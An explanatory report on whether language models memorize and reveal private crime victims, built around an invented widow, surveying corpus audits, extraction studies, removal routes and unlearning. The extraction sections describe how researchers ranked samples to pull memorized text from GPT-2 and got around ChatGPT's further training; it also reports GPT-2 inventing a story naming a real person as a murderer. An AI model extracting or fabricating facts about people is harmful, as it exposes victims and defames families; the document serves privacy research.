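# Memorization of private crime victims in AI training data, and the case for unlearning

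## What it means for a model to memorize a crime victim

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. Companies train these models on enormous collections of text, mostly web pages, including many news reports, court papers and forum threads about crimes. These pages name victims and the relatives who outlived them, and the finished model can reproduce some of the details about these people years later. Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce a specific passage or fact from the text it was trained on. Unlearning is the attempt to undo this by changing the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the text.

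Nobody seems to have measured how often models memorize crime victims as a group. The evidence comes from related cases, such as novels, Wikipedia facts, scholarly references and volunteers who looked up their own names, and it applies only partly to victims.

### Private victims

A private victim is a person the public knows only because of a crime against them or a relative. A mayor who is robbed is not a private victim, because the public already knew the mayor. A victim who later campaigns in their own name has at least partly left the category.

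Anna Lind is an invented example. In 2009 someone murdered her husband, and the trial led to a change in police practice. Fifteen news articles name her, and one forum thread also gives her street.

Politicians and actors accept publicity as part of the work, but Anna Lind became known because of something another person did. The little that the web records about her concerns a killing; for other victims it is a rape or a beating, sometimes in detail. She makes no later news that would push the old stories down. The *Columbia Journalism Review* recounts how old arrests and minor crimes began to turn up in searches for people's names after newspapers digitized their archives. *Article Removal Request*, a page from The Gazette in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, mentions children who google a parent. Both sources concern people whom the police once accused, but old stories also turn up in searches for victims,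 who did nothing wrong.

The opposing consideration is newsworthiness, the claim that the public interest in a fact outweighs a person's wish to keep it private. OpenAI weighs that claim when someone asks it to keep personal details out of ChatGPT. *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* lists nine factors, including whether the person has a public role and how old and sensitive the information is. One covers criminal convictions and allegations and another covers children, but none mentions victims, so Anna Lind would have to rely on the general ones. She would probably have a strong case for removing her street, which reveals nothing about the murder or the police. Her case for removing the murder would be weaker because the trial changed how the police work, and her case for removing her name would fall somewhere between the two.

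### How training leaves a passage recoverable

Developers first gather the text the model will learn from, called the training corpus. Software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model consists mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers that it uses to predict the next token. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early predictions are close to random. After each round of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next a little more probable, and it repeats this over the whole corpus.

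Training treats every regularity in the corpus alike. If the words "widow of" often follow "Anna Lind", the same kind of small weight changes that produce correct English spelling also make "widow of" more probable after her name.

A language model can reproduce some of its training text even though its weights contain no file of that text that an engineer could find and delete. OpenAI's conclusion that its models keep no copies of their training text is right about files, but misleading if it suggests that a model cannot reproduce an article. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could produce the first Harry Potter novel almost verbatim from its opening words. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's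 claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that a Munich court ruled in November 2025 that memorized song lyrics in a model amount to reproduction under copyright law. The ruling does not settle any question about Anna Lind's privacy, but the court did treat model weights as able to contain a text.

Researchers partly understand why a model reproduces some passages and not others. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini led several of the first studies of extraction, which means querying a model to get memorized training text out of it. In the earliest, on the small model GPT-2, his team checked 1,800 passages by hand and confirmed that about 600 were memorized. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, Carlini (2025) explains that a model is more likely to reproduce a passage if the passage is repeated in the training data, if the model is larger, or if the query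 is longer. A query with 500 words of the original context draws out much more than one with 50. As a control, the researchers ran the same test on models trained on other text. Among these, larger models did not reproduce more, so better guessing cannot explain why larger models reproduce more of the text they were trained on.

Carlini cautions that a passage that occurs only once in its exact wording may have any number of near-duplicates. Newspapers reprint agency copy with small changes, so Anna Lind's 15 articles could be 15 independent texts or one text and 14 light edits of it, and the difference matters for memorization.

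### Copied passages, stored facts, false statements

Verbatim memorization is the exact reproduction of training text. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) tests for it by splitting a training document in two, giving the model the first part and checking whether it produces the second word for word. Factual memorization means the model can answer questions about what a document said, using different words. A model could fail to recite a single sentence about the Lind murder and still tell a user that Anna Lind is the widow of a man murdered in 2009. A check that looks only for copied sentences would miss this. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) treats such knowledge as a weaker form of verbatim memorization and notes that the facts include personal data.

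Models learn facts and memorize exact wording under different conditions. Kirchenbauer and colleagues wrote documents about invented events, mixed them into ordinary web text at a rate of 5%, and continued training several Llama and Gemma models on the mixture. Varied documents (news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries) improved the models' answers more than bare lists of the same facts did. The researchers acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the models learning what the invented events were generally like. If the pattern holds, a model would learn the facts about Anna Lind better from 15 independently written articles than from 15 reprints, but the reprints would do more to make it memorize the exact sentences.

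A model can store a fact in its weights and still fail to recall it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each model first had to continue the original passage from just before the point where the fact appears. It then answered plain questions about the fact, in different wordings and in both directions. For Anna Lind, that would mean asking whom she married and also who the murdered man's widow is. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95–98% of the facts in the original context, but without step-by-step reasoning they could not recall 25–33% of them. Obscure facts were almost as likely as popular ones to be in the weights, but models recalled them less, often by more than 25 percentage points. When models could reason before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts that were in the weights but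 that they had failed to recall directly.

If a model answers "I don't know" to one question about a victim, that is therefore weak evidence that its weights hold nothing about them. The wording of the name can matter too, as *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses, and a widow may well have changed hers. However, even the obscure facts in the Wikipedia test had a Wikipedia page behind them. Most private victims have much less written about them, so a model may be less likely to have memorized them.

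Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put coverage and model size into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored each reference between 0 and 1 for how far it matched a real publication. To the 16 models best suited to the comparison they fitted

quality = σ(α·log₁₀P + β·log₁₀S + γ)

where P is the number of weights and S the number of scholarly works on the topic, a stand-in for how often the topic occurs in the corpus. The constants α, β and γ come from the fit, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation. Because of the logarithms, what counts is multiplication: on a straight-line approximation, ten times the literature on a topic raised the score by about 0.08, and ten times the weights raised it by about 0.22 among the Llama models.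 If anything similar holds for people, a victim's coverage can stay exactly as it was while each larger model recalls it better. That is a real "if", since a reference list is a long way from a murder report.

Models tend to fabricate more about a concept the less often it appears in the training corpus, according to earlier research summarized in *PhantomBench* (2026). For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound on a model's error rate just after it is trained on its corpus, equal to the share of those facts that appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of them wrong, because nothing else in the corpus helps it pick the one right date out of 365. Later training does not necessarily fix this, because most tests give a point for a correct answer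 and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing scores better.

Anna Lind's street is a fact of this sort, because it appears in only one thread and many other streets would be plausible. The bound applies to an average over many facts, so a model could still have memorized hers. A model that names the wrong street also harms the people who live there.

A familiar name can lead a model to invent facts about a person. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, through a mechanism that switches off when the model recognizes a name. The mechanism can switch off even when the model holds nothing about the person beyond the name, and the model then produces a plausible falsehood. Fifteen articles might be enough for recognition but too few for accuracy. Such a falsehood can also be made entirely of real pieces.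 AIhub's *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (2021) describes a news story GPT-2 wrote about an actual murder, which named as the killer a person who was the victim of an unrelated murder.

A model can also state true facts about a person that it has not memorized. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026), 303 EU residents checked what GPT-4o produced about them. It was right at least 60% of the time for 11 of 50 attributes, including gender, hair colour and languages. GPT-4o may have inferred much of this from the names, since a name like Anna Lind suggests a woman who may speak Swedish. Evidence that a model memorized a victim has to be a fact that nobody could guess from the name, such as the year of the murder.

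### Answers from the weights and answers from the web

Many products also use retrieval, which means they look up web pages when a user asks a question and answer from those pages. OpenAI gives both training and retrieval as reasons why ChatGPT may show information about a person. The difference matters a great deal for someone like Anna Lind. Little has been written about her, which gives her some protection against memorization but almost none against retrieval, because a search can find her details in a single thread. A product can therefore show her correct street, with a link, even if its model has memorized nothing about her.

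The remedies therefore differ. Taking the thread offline stops retrieval from it but doesn't change the model's weights, and even a perfect unlearning method would leave the thread online for the next search. A website may also need to block training and search separately. *What OpenAI knows about you* (Axios, 2024) explains that OpenAI uses one crawler, a program that fetches web pages, to collect training text and another for ChatGPT's search, so a forum that blocks only the first remains open to the second.

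### Five places to delete from

A victim's details can be on the source page, in a search engine's index, in a training corpus, in a model's weights, and in what a product shows its users. Different organisations control these places, and deleting the details from one rarely removes them from the others.

She depends on the publisher to change or remove the source page. According to iMediaEthics' *Iowa newspaper offers unpublishing form for crime victims, non-violent crime stories*, The Gazette considers requests from crime victims who want their names out of its stories, but it will not unpublish stories about crimes that caused a death. A newspaper with that rule might remove her name but would keep the murder report. BirminghamWatch (2025) notes that such programmes are voluntary in the United States, while courts in Europe have occasionally forced a publisher to comply. Removing a page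 also keeps it out of later retrieval and later corpora, but does nothing about copies that others have already made. She would have to succeed with every publisher of the 15 articles and with the forum.

Search engines can delist a page, which removes it from the results for a person's name but leaves it online. In Europe, a victim can seek delisting through an erasure request, a legal demand that an organisation delete data about the person making it, often called the right to be forgotten. Someone who searches for her husband's name may still find the page, and crawlers that follow links from page to page can reach it without using search results.

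A page is harder to remove from the training corpus, because much of the corpus passes through archives that nobody edits. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has archived the public web since 2007, and many models are trained on its collections. Its director explains in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025) that it cannot alter archive files after publication without breaking them, so it leaves unwanted web addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public lookup tools. The old files still contain the page. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a trade body for American publishers demanded that Common Crawl remove its members' content from the datasets.

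Model developers can clean their own training data. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* describes filtering out sites that aggregate personal data, removing duplicates, and masking personal details with a tool before training. The tool might well catch a street name, but the victim's name in a newspaper's murder report is a less obvious target. Cleaning the data also changes only models trained afterward. Outsiders can rarely inspect the data to see whether it included articles about her, so they have to rely on membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given text was part of its training.

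Unlearning means deleting information from a model's weights. Exact unlearning retrains the model without the unwanted data, which takes nearly as much computation as the original training. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to imitate that result. Both require a forget set, the data the model should lose, and a retain set, the data on which its behaviour should not change. These sets are hard to define in Anna Lind's case because the articles that name her also report the trial and the change in police practice. If the forget set contains the whole articles, the model loses some public history, but if it contains only the sentences about her, the remaining text may still identify her. Even perfect unlearning applies to only one model, and a later model trained on the same corpus could memorize her details again.

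A company can also act at the last place, the product's output, by installing a filter that blocks certain answers and leaves the weights unchanged. A filter is quick to install and can catch retrieved answers as well as memorized ones. Survivors of Jeffrey Epstein's abuse have gone to court over what a deployed product showed. When OpenAI grants a removal request, it agrees to keep the data out of the responses of one product, ChatGPT, and tells applicants to contact websites and search engines separately. A filter that reacts to the name "Anna Lind" may miss a question that refers to her as the widow in the 2009 case, and if a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the filter.

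## Audits of training data: how crime coverage gets in

Auditing a training corpus means searching its text, so researchers can audit only published corpora, and the companies behind the best-known chatbots mostly keep theirs private. Nobody seems to have counted crime victims in an open corpus, although the tools to do it exist. Auditors have counted websites, duplicate documents and a few kinds of personal data, and their counts show fairly well how reports like those about Anna Lind get into training data.

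### From a police statement to a corpus

Suppose the police issued a short statement on the morning after the Lind murder that gave the place and the dead man's age but not his name. A local reporter learned the names from a neighbour and printed them, with a paragraph about the widow. Other papers in the same group ran the story with a new headline and a shorter ending. When the trial began, someone pasted part of an article into a forum thread and added the widow's street.

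*Reading the News* (2026) describes a training corpus made from 21.7 million articles of the Swedish publisher Bonnier News. It reports that the publisher's titles often run each other's content, leaving many near-identical articles.

Crawlers make the next copies. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Common Crawl's archive holds more than 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month. The crawler copies whatever is online on the day it visits, so an article from 2009 can enter a crawl in 2019 and again in 2025. *Infini-News* (2026) indexes about 1.36 billion articles from Common Crawl's separate news crawl, compared with 1.12 billion in Factiva, a commercial news database. In a test on 48 hours of the news crawl, searches of the whole index returned roughly ten times as many articles as searches limited to a hand-picked list of established publishers.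 Small local papers, where most crime reports start, are probably well represented among the additional articles.

Dataset makers then extract the text from the archived pages, discard what their filters mark as low quality, remove duplicates and publish the result, which developers download and train on. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes the same process for images and captions, and notes that datasets are now so large that curators no longer look at each item. So the last person to decide whether Anna Lind's name should appear was a newspaper editor or forum moderator in 2009, who had no reason to think about language models.

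### News, forums and court papers

In 2023 *The Washington Post* analysed C4, a corpus that Google made by filtering a single snapshot of Common Crawl. Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*, written by two of the journalists, explains that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had rebuilt C4 and first sent them a list of its 1,000 largest sites, which held only 8% of the text. The journalists then obtained the full list of 15.7 million domains and put a searchable version online. A victim can use it to check whether the local paper is in C4, but not whether a particular article is.

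*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) compared ten corpora and found the same wide spread across sites. *The New York Times* supplied more pages to C4 than any other site, but they made up less than 0.05% of the corpus, or fewer than 183,000 of 365 million pages. Very small newspapers can also be in the corpus.

Elazar and colleagues' software can also count the documents that contain a given phrase. They used it to search four corpora for questions from standard AI tests, and found some of the tests there in full. The same search would work for a person's name, but finding victims this way would require a list of their names. If the tool were public, people could use it to gather information about others as well as to find themselves, a risk that Hong and colleagues point out for a similar tool.

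News also survives the filtering of newer corpora. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual companion FineWeb-2, open corpora filtered from Common Crawl crawls dating back to 2013. This suggests that quality filters let ordinary news prose through, which is unsurprising because they are meant to keep edited prose. However, state media are not the local crime press, and the figure doesn't show how many of the articles concern crimes.

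The filter used to build C4 dropped every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene terms. The list includes "rape", so the filter excluded reports that used the word but kept reports of murders. This accidentally protected some victims of sexual violence, but only when the reporter used a word on the list.

Copyright has the opposite accidental effect. The Pile, a widely used open corpus, went offline after criticism over pirated books, and its successor, the Common Pile, contains only public-domain and openly licensed text. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes another such collection, with 199.3 billion tokens of American newspapers and 110.8 billion of French ones, all in the public domain. These corpora would mostly exclude the 2009 articles about Anna Lind, which are still under copyright, but would include coverage that named a widow in 1909.

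The evidence on forums is thinner. OSCAR, another of the ten corpora, contains many near-copies of the standard help page for a popular forum program. Its most common duplicate, a notice about registering to log in, occurs 1.8 million times. Crawlers evidently collected forum pages in bulk. These duplicates don't show whether threads on crimes were among those pages, but crawlers had no obvious reason to skip them.

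The Pile included a large set of American court opinions, but no audit seems to have counted the victims named in them. The closest audit of court papers, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), examined scanned documents that became public through lawsuits against tobacco companies and that developers later used to train document classifiers. The auditors found Social Security numbers, birth dates and home addresses of employees, job applicants and people who had written to the companies. None of them were parties to the lawsuits. A murder victim's widow is in a similar position, because the case is between the state and the accused and she enters the record as a witness.

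The strongest evidence about named private people comes from CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions. Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of it and searched the captions. They confirmed by hand 22 items that linked a full name to a sexual orientation, eight of them from news sites, and 42 that linked a full name to a religion, about a third of them from news sites. These counts are minimums, because the auditors reported only what they had checked themselves. They also found a photograph of an unconscious child in hospital, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. Pictures like this often came from news articles or blogs, and a parent may well have agreed to the article, but that is not consent to the picture's use in a dataset.

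### What personal-data filters catch

Email addresses have a fixed form, with an @ sign and a domain, so a short search pattern finds nearly all of them. Elazar and colleagues used patterns to search for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and estimated that C4 holds 7.6 million email addresses and 19.7 million phone numbers. They did not count names or home addresses, which have no fixed form.

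The patterns also produce false matches. The researchers checked 100 random matches of each kind in each corpus. In C4, 92% of the apparent phone numbers were real, compared with 66% in a much larger relative of C4. Masking every match in the larger corpus would also blank out many harmless numbers.

Finding names requires a different tool, one that uses the surrounding words to classify a phrase as a person, a place or something else. Hong and colleagues ran one, Microsoft's Presidio, on 12.8 million captions. It flagged names in about 1.3 million of them and addresses in 370,000, but the auditors found that many of the flags were wrong. They add that such tools miss personal information that depends on context.

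Coverage of the trial might include a sentence like this invented one: "Anna Lind told the court that she had waited up for her husband until two." A search for emails and phone numbers would find nothing to remove. FineWeb's filtering, which masks email and IP addresses but not names, would leave the sentence unchanged. A name detector would probably find "Anna Lind", but it would also find the judge, the reporter and the prime minister, and masking them all would destroy much of what makes news useful for training. Even then, a reader would learn that the victim's widow had waited up until two, and could tell from the rest of the article which murder it was.

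The filters have a better chance with the forum thread. Address detectors look for things like a street and house number next to a name, so they may well catch hers. A post that describes the yellow house at the end of the street, and names the street a few lines later, is much harder to catch. If the thread is in Swedish, there is little published evidence either way, since Hong and colleagues concentrated on English.

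### What deduplication removes

Dataset makers remove repeated documents mainly to save computation and improve the model, but this also helps protect privacy, because repeated passages are easier to extract from the model. The simplest method computes a short code, called a hash, from each document's text and discards any document whose code has already appeared. Changing even one character changes the code, so this method removes only exact copies. *FrenchNews-7* (2026) applied it to 87,769 articles from 13 French outlets and removed 132 of them, or 0.15%.

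Finding near-duplicates takes more work. The Swedish corpus was deduplicated by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one article into another, linking the pairs that were close enough, and keeping only the longest article in each linked group. Together with quality filters, this cut the corpus by nearly a third, from 21.7 million articles to 14.6 million. The French and Swedish results are not directly comparable, because the Swedish newspapers share an owner and the Swedish figure includes articles discarded for other reasons. Still, exact matching clearly misses most of the rewriting that newspapers do.

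In Anna Lind's case, if the 15 articles were one agency report and 14 light edits of it, the Swedish method would leave one and the hash method would probably leave all 15. If 15 reporters wrote independently, both methods would leave all 15. The rule of keeping the longest version also works against her, because the longest report of a murder is likely to include the most about the family.

Deduplication can also miss copies of an article in different crawls. FineWeb, whose English part covers crawls from 2013 to 2025, is deduplicated only within each crawl. An article that stayed online all that time could appear once for every crawl that reached it, even if no other newspaper copied it.

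### Asking for removal

Most of these corpora draw on Common Crawl. In November 2025 *The Atlantic* reported that some content from publishers that had asked Common Crawl to remove it was still available, according to Search Engine Land's summary. The investigation also found millions of paywalled articles in the archive, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. If that is right, a report about a victim that only a few subscribers could read may have reached many AI developers.

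Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, replied on the same day. He denied that the crawler goes behind paywalls or that the organisation had lied to publishers, and said it had worked with those that asked for removal, including *The New York Times*. But he accepted that the published archive files stay as they are. He added that a "no captures" result in the public lookup tool reflects how the index works, not what the archive stores. A publisher that checks the tool after a removal request can therefore see an empty result while the article is still in the files.

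Anna Lind is in a weaker position than a publisher because Skrenta writes about requests from publishers and rights-holders, and Lind owns neither the articles nor the forum. Even if every publisher of those pages asked on her behalf, any corpus already made from the archive would still contain them. C4 came from one snapshot and does not change when Common Crawl leaves an address out of its next crawl. The American publishers' trade body that demanded deletion in June 2026 was acting in its members' commercial interests, but if it succeeded, the victims named in its members' articles would benefit without having asked.

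Deleting the source page can also leave part of the record behind. CommonPool's makers distribute a table of image links and captions, and each user downloads the images from the original sites. Every link worked when they built the dataset in March 2023. When Hong and colleagues tried the links in April 2025, 21.4% failed, nearly a fifth of those because the site refused access, but the captions were still in the table. A newspaper that took down a photograph of a victim would have removed the picture from future downloads but left the name in the caption. Asking dataset makers directly may not help either. When someone found their own medical records through LAION-5B, the image dataset that preceded CommonPool, one of its creators told them that the hosting website was responsible.

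Images of child sexual abuse are the only victim material that dataset makers are known to have searched for and removed. LAION's developers withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after a researcher found such images among its links, and released a version without those links in August 2024. Police and child-protection groups keep digital fingerprints of known images, so datasets can be checked for them, but nothing comparable exists for names in text. On 26 August 2026 an anonymous survivor filed a proposed class action in California against Elon Musk's company xAI, alleging that it trained its chatbot Grok on images of her abuse (The Star, *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images*). CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images* explains that the claim about training relies on Grok's terms of service, which treat anything posted on Musk's platform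 X as training material, so the claim is an inference, not an audit finding. xAI did not comment to reporters. Musk had said in January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. The company has since sued several of its own users over such images, which *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) treats as a test of where responsibility lies. Neither Musk's statement nor these suits address the allegation about training.

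### Presence and learning

Hong and colleagues note that personal information in a dataset does not guarantee that a model will leak it. Developers usually apply their own filters to a downloaded corpus and mix it with other sources, and they may use only part of it. A model may also be trained on a passage without retaining anything recoverable from it. Conversely, a search of C4 that finds no mention of Anna Lind does not show that articles about her were absent from the unpublished corpus behind a commercial chatbot.

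If a search of FineWeb-2 found all 15 articles and the thread, it would show that a model trained on the whole corpus could have learned who she is and where she lived. Someone would still have to question the model to find out whether it did.

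## Extraction tests: what trained models give back

In 2020, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues ran the first large-scale extraction test on a web-trained model. They used GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from pages linked on Reddit. For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, they generated 600,000 samples of about 200 words each and searched them for copies of training text, without looking for any particular person.

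The researchers had 600,000 samples, too many to check by hand, so they ranked them first. They prioritized samples that GPT-2 scored as much more probable than a comparison did, such as a smaller version of GPT-2 or an ordinary file-compression program. The two give a bland, fluent sentence similar scores, but if only the large model scores a sentence as probable, it may well have memorized it. The researchers picked 1,800 samples this way, searched the web for each one, and had OpenAI compare the suspected copies with the training corpus. This confirmed that 604 samples, a third of those checked, were memorized. Among the samples picked by the best ranking method, two-thirds were memorized.

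The researchers then sorted the 604 memorized samples into overlapping categories. Of these, 109 were news, 53 were forum or wiki entries, 46 contained names of individuals, and 32 contained contact details. The 46 excludes samples with names in news stories because the researchers did not want to count politicians and journalists. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a murder victim named in a memorized news report would count toward the 109 and not the 46. AIhub puts the share of memorized samples with names or contact details at about 13%. That matches the 46 and the 32 added together, so it also appears to leave out names in news samples.

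The 109 news samples probably don't include many victims, though. Most were about American politics, and many were lists of headlines from one website, The Hill. GPT-2 was also trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, so a murder report in a small local paper would have been included only if someone had posted it there. Corpora built from Common Crawl can include such reports even if nobody linked to them on Reddit.

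The study also introduced a way to grade memorization by how rare the text is. A passage is "k-eidetic memorized" if some prompt makes the model produce it as the most probable continuation and it appears in at most k documents of the corpus. If a corpus held each page about Anna Lind once, her name would have a k of 16 and her street a k of 1. GPT-2 memorized some texts at k = 1, including the usernames of six people in a chat log. However, one document can repeat a text many times. The researchers list nine random strings that GPT-2 had memorized from one document each, and each string appeared between 10 and 311 times in its document. A street that one person mentioned once in a thread is harder to extract.

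### A real murder with the wrong killer

In this study, GPT-2 generated a news story about the real murder of a woman in 2013 and named a victim of a 2016 nightclub shooting as her killer. The story also described an indictment and an arrest. No document in the training corpus mentioned the two crimes together.

Anyone who checked this story would find that the murder happened and that the supposed killer was a real person whom the press had linked to a shooting. These facts make the story more believable than one with invented names, and the story wrongs two families. Later chatbots have also made false murder claims, and people have filed complaints.

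No training document contains the story, so it is not k-eidetic memorization for any k. Carlini and colleagues classed it as a violation of contextual integrity, the principle that information should stay within the setting for which people shared it. They apply the same idea to contact details that a man had posted for a software project and that GPT-2 produced in a context involving no such project. The idea fits private victims well because their details are seldom secret, and they usually object to those details appearing in a new setting.

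GPT-2 also reproduced text that had since disappeared from the web. The examples were mundane, such as error logs from a misconfigured server that was later fixed, but the researchers point out that a model trained only on public pages can become an accidental archive of them. If such a model had memorized Anna Lind's street, a stranger could get it from the model even after search engines no longer listed it.

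### Commercial chatbots

GPT-2 only continued whatever text it was given, whereas developers train chatbots further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Work that first appeared in 2023 showed that this further training did not suppress memorized text. According to the summary in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), researchers extracted gigabytes of training text from various models and found a way around ChatGPT's additional training. Carlini, who took part, writes that ChatGPT reproduced memorized text at a much higher rate than earlier models and that the team could not explain why. Nearly all of this text was boilerplate that appeared in many places on the web, which is somewhat reassuring for people whose details appear in only a few.

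In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues extracted nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and most of it from two other commercial models, though most of their attempts on copyrighted books yielded a tenth of the text or less. Together with the 2025 results on Llama 3.1 70B, this shows that commercial models can reproduce long passages. It is much weaker evidence about private victims, because the researchers chose books they expected to find, and a famous novel is copied and quoted online far more often than a provincial murder report.

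According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), most extraction studies give the model part of a known passage and count only an exact match with the rest. They therefore miss any fact about a victim that the model reproduces in different words.

Research on personal information is closer to the case of private crime victims, but most of it has studied other kinds of information or other people. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) warns that models memorize and produce personal information without complex attacks, but it focuses on character-based kinds rather than facts told in sentences. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (October 2026) reports many birthdays, email addresses and home addresses in C4, but it tests for leaks of such details by questioning Llama 3.2 about 28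 public figures, including athletes, actors and federal judges.

### Scoring the link between a person and a fact

A victim who asks what a model holds about her wants to know which facts it associates with her, not whether it memorized a particular passage. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduces a test for that question called WikiMem, which draws on Wikidata, a public database of facts that volunteers maintain. Staufer took the 243 properties, such as occupation, spouse, blood type and "convicted of", that Wikidata records for at least 100 people, and made more than 5,000 test sentences with gaps for a name and a value.

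Suppose Anna Lind was born in Uppsala. The test takes the sentence "Anna Lind was born in Uppsala" and measures how much it surprises the model. The measure is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is low when the model gives the words a high probability. Then the test swaps in 100 false birthplaces taken from other people's entries. Comparing the raw numbers would be unfair, because some towns are common in any text and some go well with a Swedish-sounding name. Staufer therefore corrects each one:

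s(h, v) = [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h, v)] − α · mean[NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h̃, v)]

In the formula, h is the person, v is the value, and h₀ is a generic subject such as "this person". The formula takes the mean over h̃, which stands for scrambled versions of the name, such as "Anna Lidn". The first bracket measures how much more probable the sentence becomes when the person's name replaces the generic subject. The second subtracts the boost that a similar-looking name would also give. Staufer sets α to 1, which cancels the two h₀ terms, so the score is how much less surprising the sentence is with the real name than with the scrambled ones.

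If Uppsala gets the highest score of the 101 birthplaces, the model has memorized the link, at least in that wording. WikiMem also measures the strength of the link by how many standard deviations the true value's lead over the best false one is above the typical gap between candidates.

Staufer ran the test on 15 open-weight models, which had 410 million to 70 billion weights, using 200 people from Wikidata. Half had a high web presence and half a low one, judged by the page views, length and number of language editions of their Wikipedia articles. Staufer used only the five most common of the 243 properties: occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. The figures below show, for four of the models, the share of links memorized and the number of people with a low web presence for whom the model had memorized none of the five properties.

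| Model | Well-known people | Lesser-known people | Lesser-known people with no link memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 26.3% | 11.7% | 7 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 22.4% | 3 of 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.0% | 13.5% | 23 of 100 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 19.4% | 6.9% | 46 of 100 |

Web presence has a large effect in every model in the published results. Memorization rises less consistently with model size than Staufer's summary suggests. Among the Pythia models, the rate for lesser-known people rose from 4.4% at 410 million weights to 11.7% at 6.9 billion, then fell to 9.5% at 12 billion. Llama 3.1 70B memorized fewer links to lesser-known people than the 8B version did. Strength, however, kept growing, from 2.73 in the smallest Pythia to 3.77 in the largest Llama, mainly for well-known people. Staufer interprets this to mean that bigger models don't necessarily memorize more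 facts but store the ones they have with more certainty. Mistral Small scored low for its size, perhaps because its developer filtered or deduplicated the corpus. If that guess is right, a developer's decisions about data can affect memorization more than model size does.

All of these rates use a strict standard, which requires the true value to come first in each of 11 phrasings. Under a lenient standard, which requires only one success, Llama 3.1 8B's rate for well-known people rises from 39% to more than 80%. The lenient rate is more relevant to someone worried about what a stranger might stumble on.

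If the trend continues below the range Staufer tested, a model would hold fewer and probably weaker links to Anna Lind than to the lesser-known people in the study. This is an extrapolation, since the study included only people listed in Wikidata.

### Ordinary people's names

Staufer and Morehouse extended WikiMem beyond Wikidata to test GPT-4o on EU residents. GPT-4o did well on attributes that a name suggests but poorly on specific facts. It gave the right date of birth for 2 of the 44 people who asked, the right place of residence for 7 of 24, and the right phone number for none of 4. It never got a sibling's name right in ten tries. It made these errors even though the prompts included the first two characters of the true answer, mixed in with 20 random pairs.

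Eight participants chose to test whether GPT-4o could state how many people they had killed, and it answered correctly for seven. These correct answers probably did not come from memorization. In the same project's tests on famous people, models commonly answered "0" regardless of the person, and "0" is correct for nearly everyone.

GPT-4o was right about 61% of the facts that participants had seen or put online, compared with 32% of other facts. This suggests some of the answers came from web pages, but people are also more likely to have posted facts that are easy to guess. For example, most participants who tested their gender said it was online, and GPT-4o got gender right 94% of the time. This must explain some of the gap.

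A follow-up paper, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026), describes four ways a model can arrive at a true statement about somebody. It may have memorized a record, inferred the fact from other cues, pieced it together from several indirect mentions, or relied on what is true of most people. Nobody can tell these apart from the answer alone, so the researchers also asked participants whether the information was already online.

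Two of the problems they report would be worse in a study of victims. First, participants said they worried most about their phone numbers and medical conditions, but fewer than 3% chose to test either. A study of bereaved people would have to ask them to send facts about a killing to the company whose model was under test, and many would reasonably refuse. Second, several people may share a name, and adding a detail to single one out can steer the model toward a stereotype. With a victim, the most obvious detail to add is the crime, but a question about "Anna Lind, whose husband was murdered" already contains the fact it is supposed to test for.

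### What counts as a success

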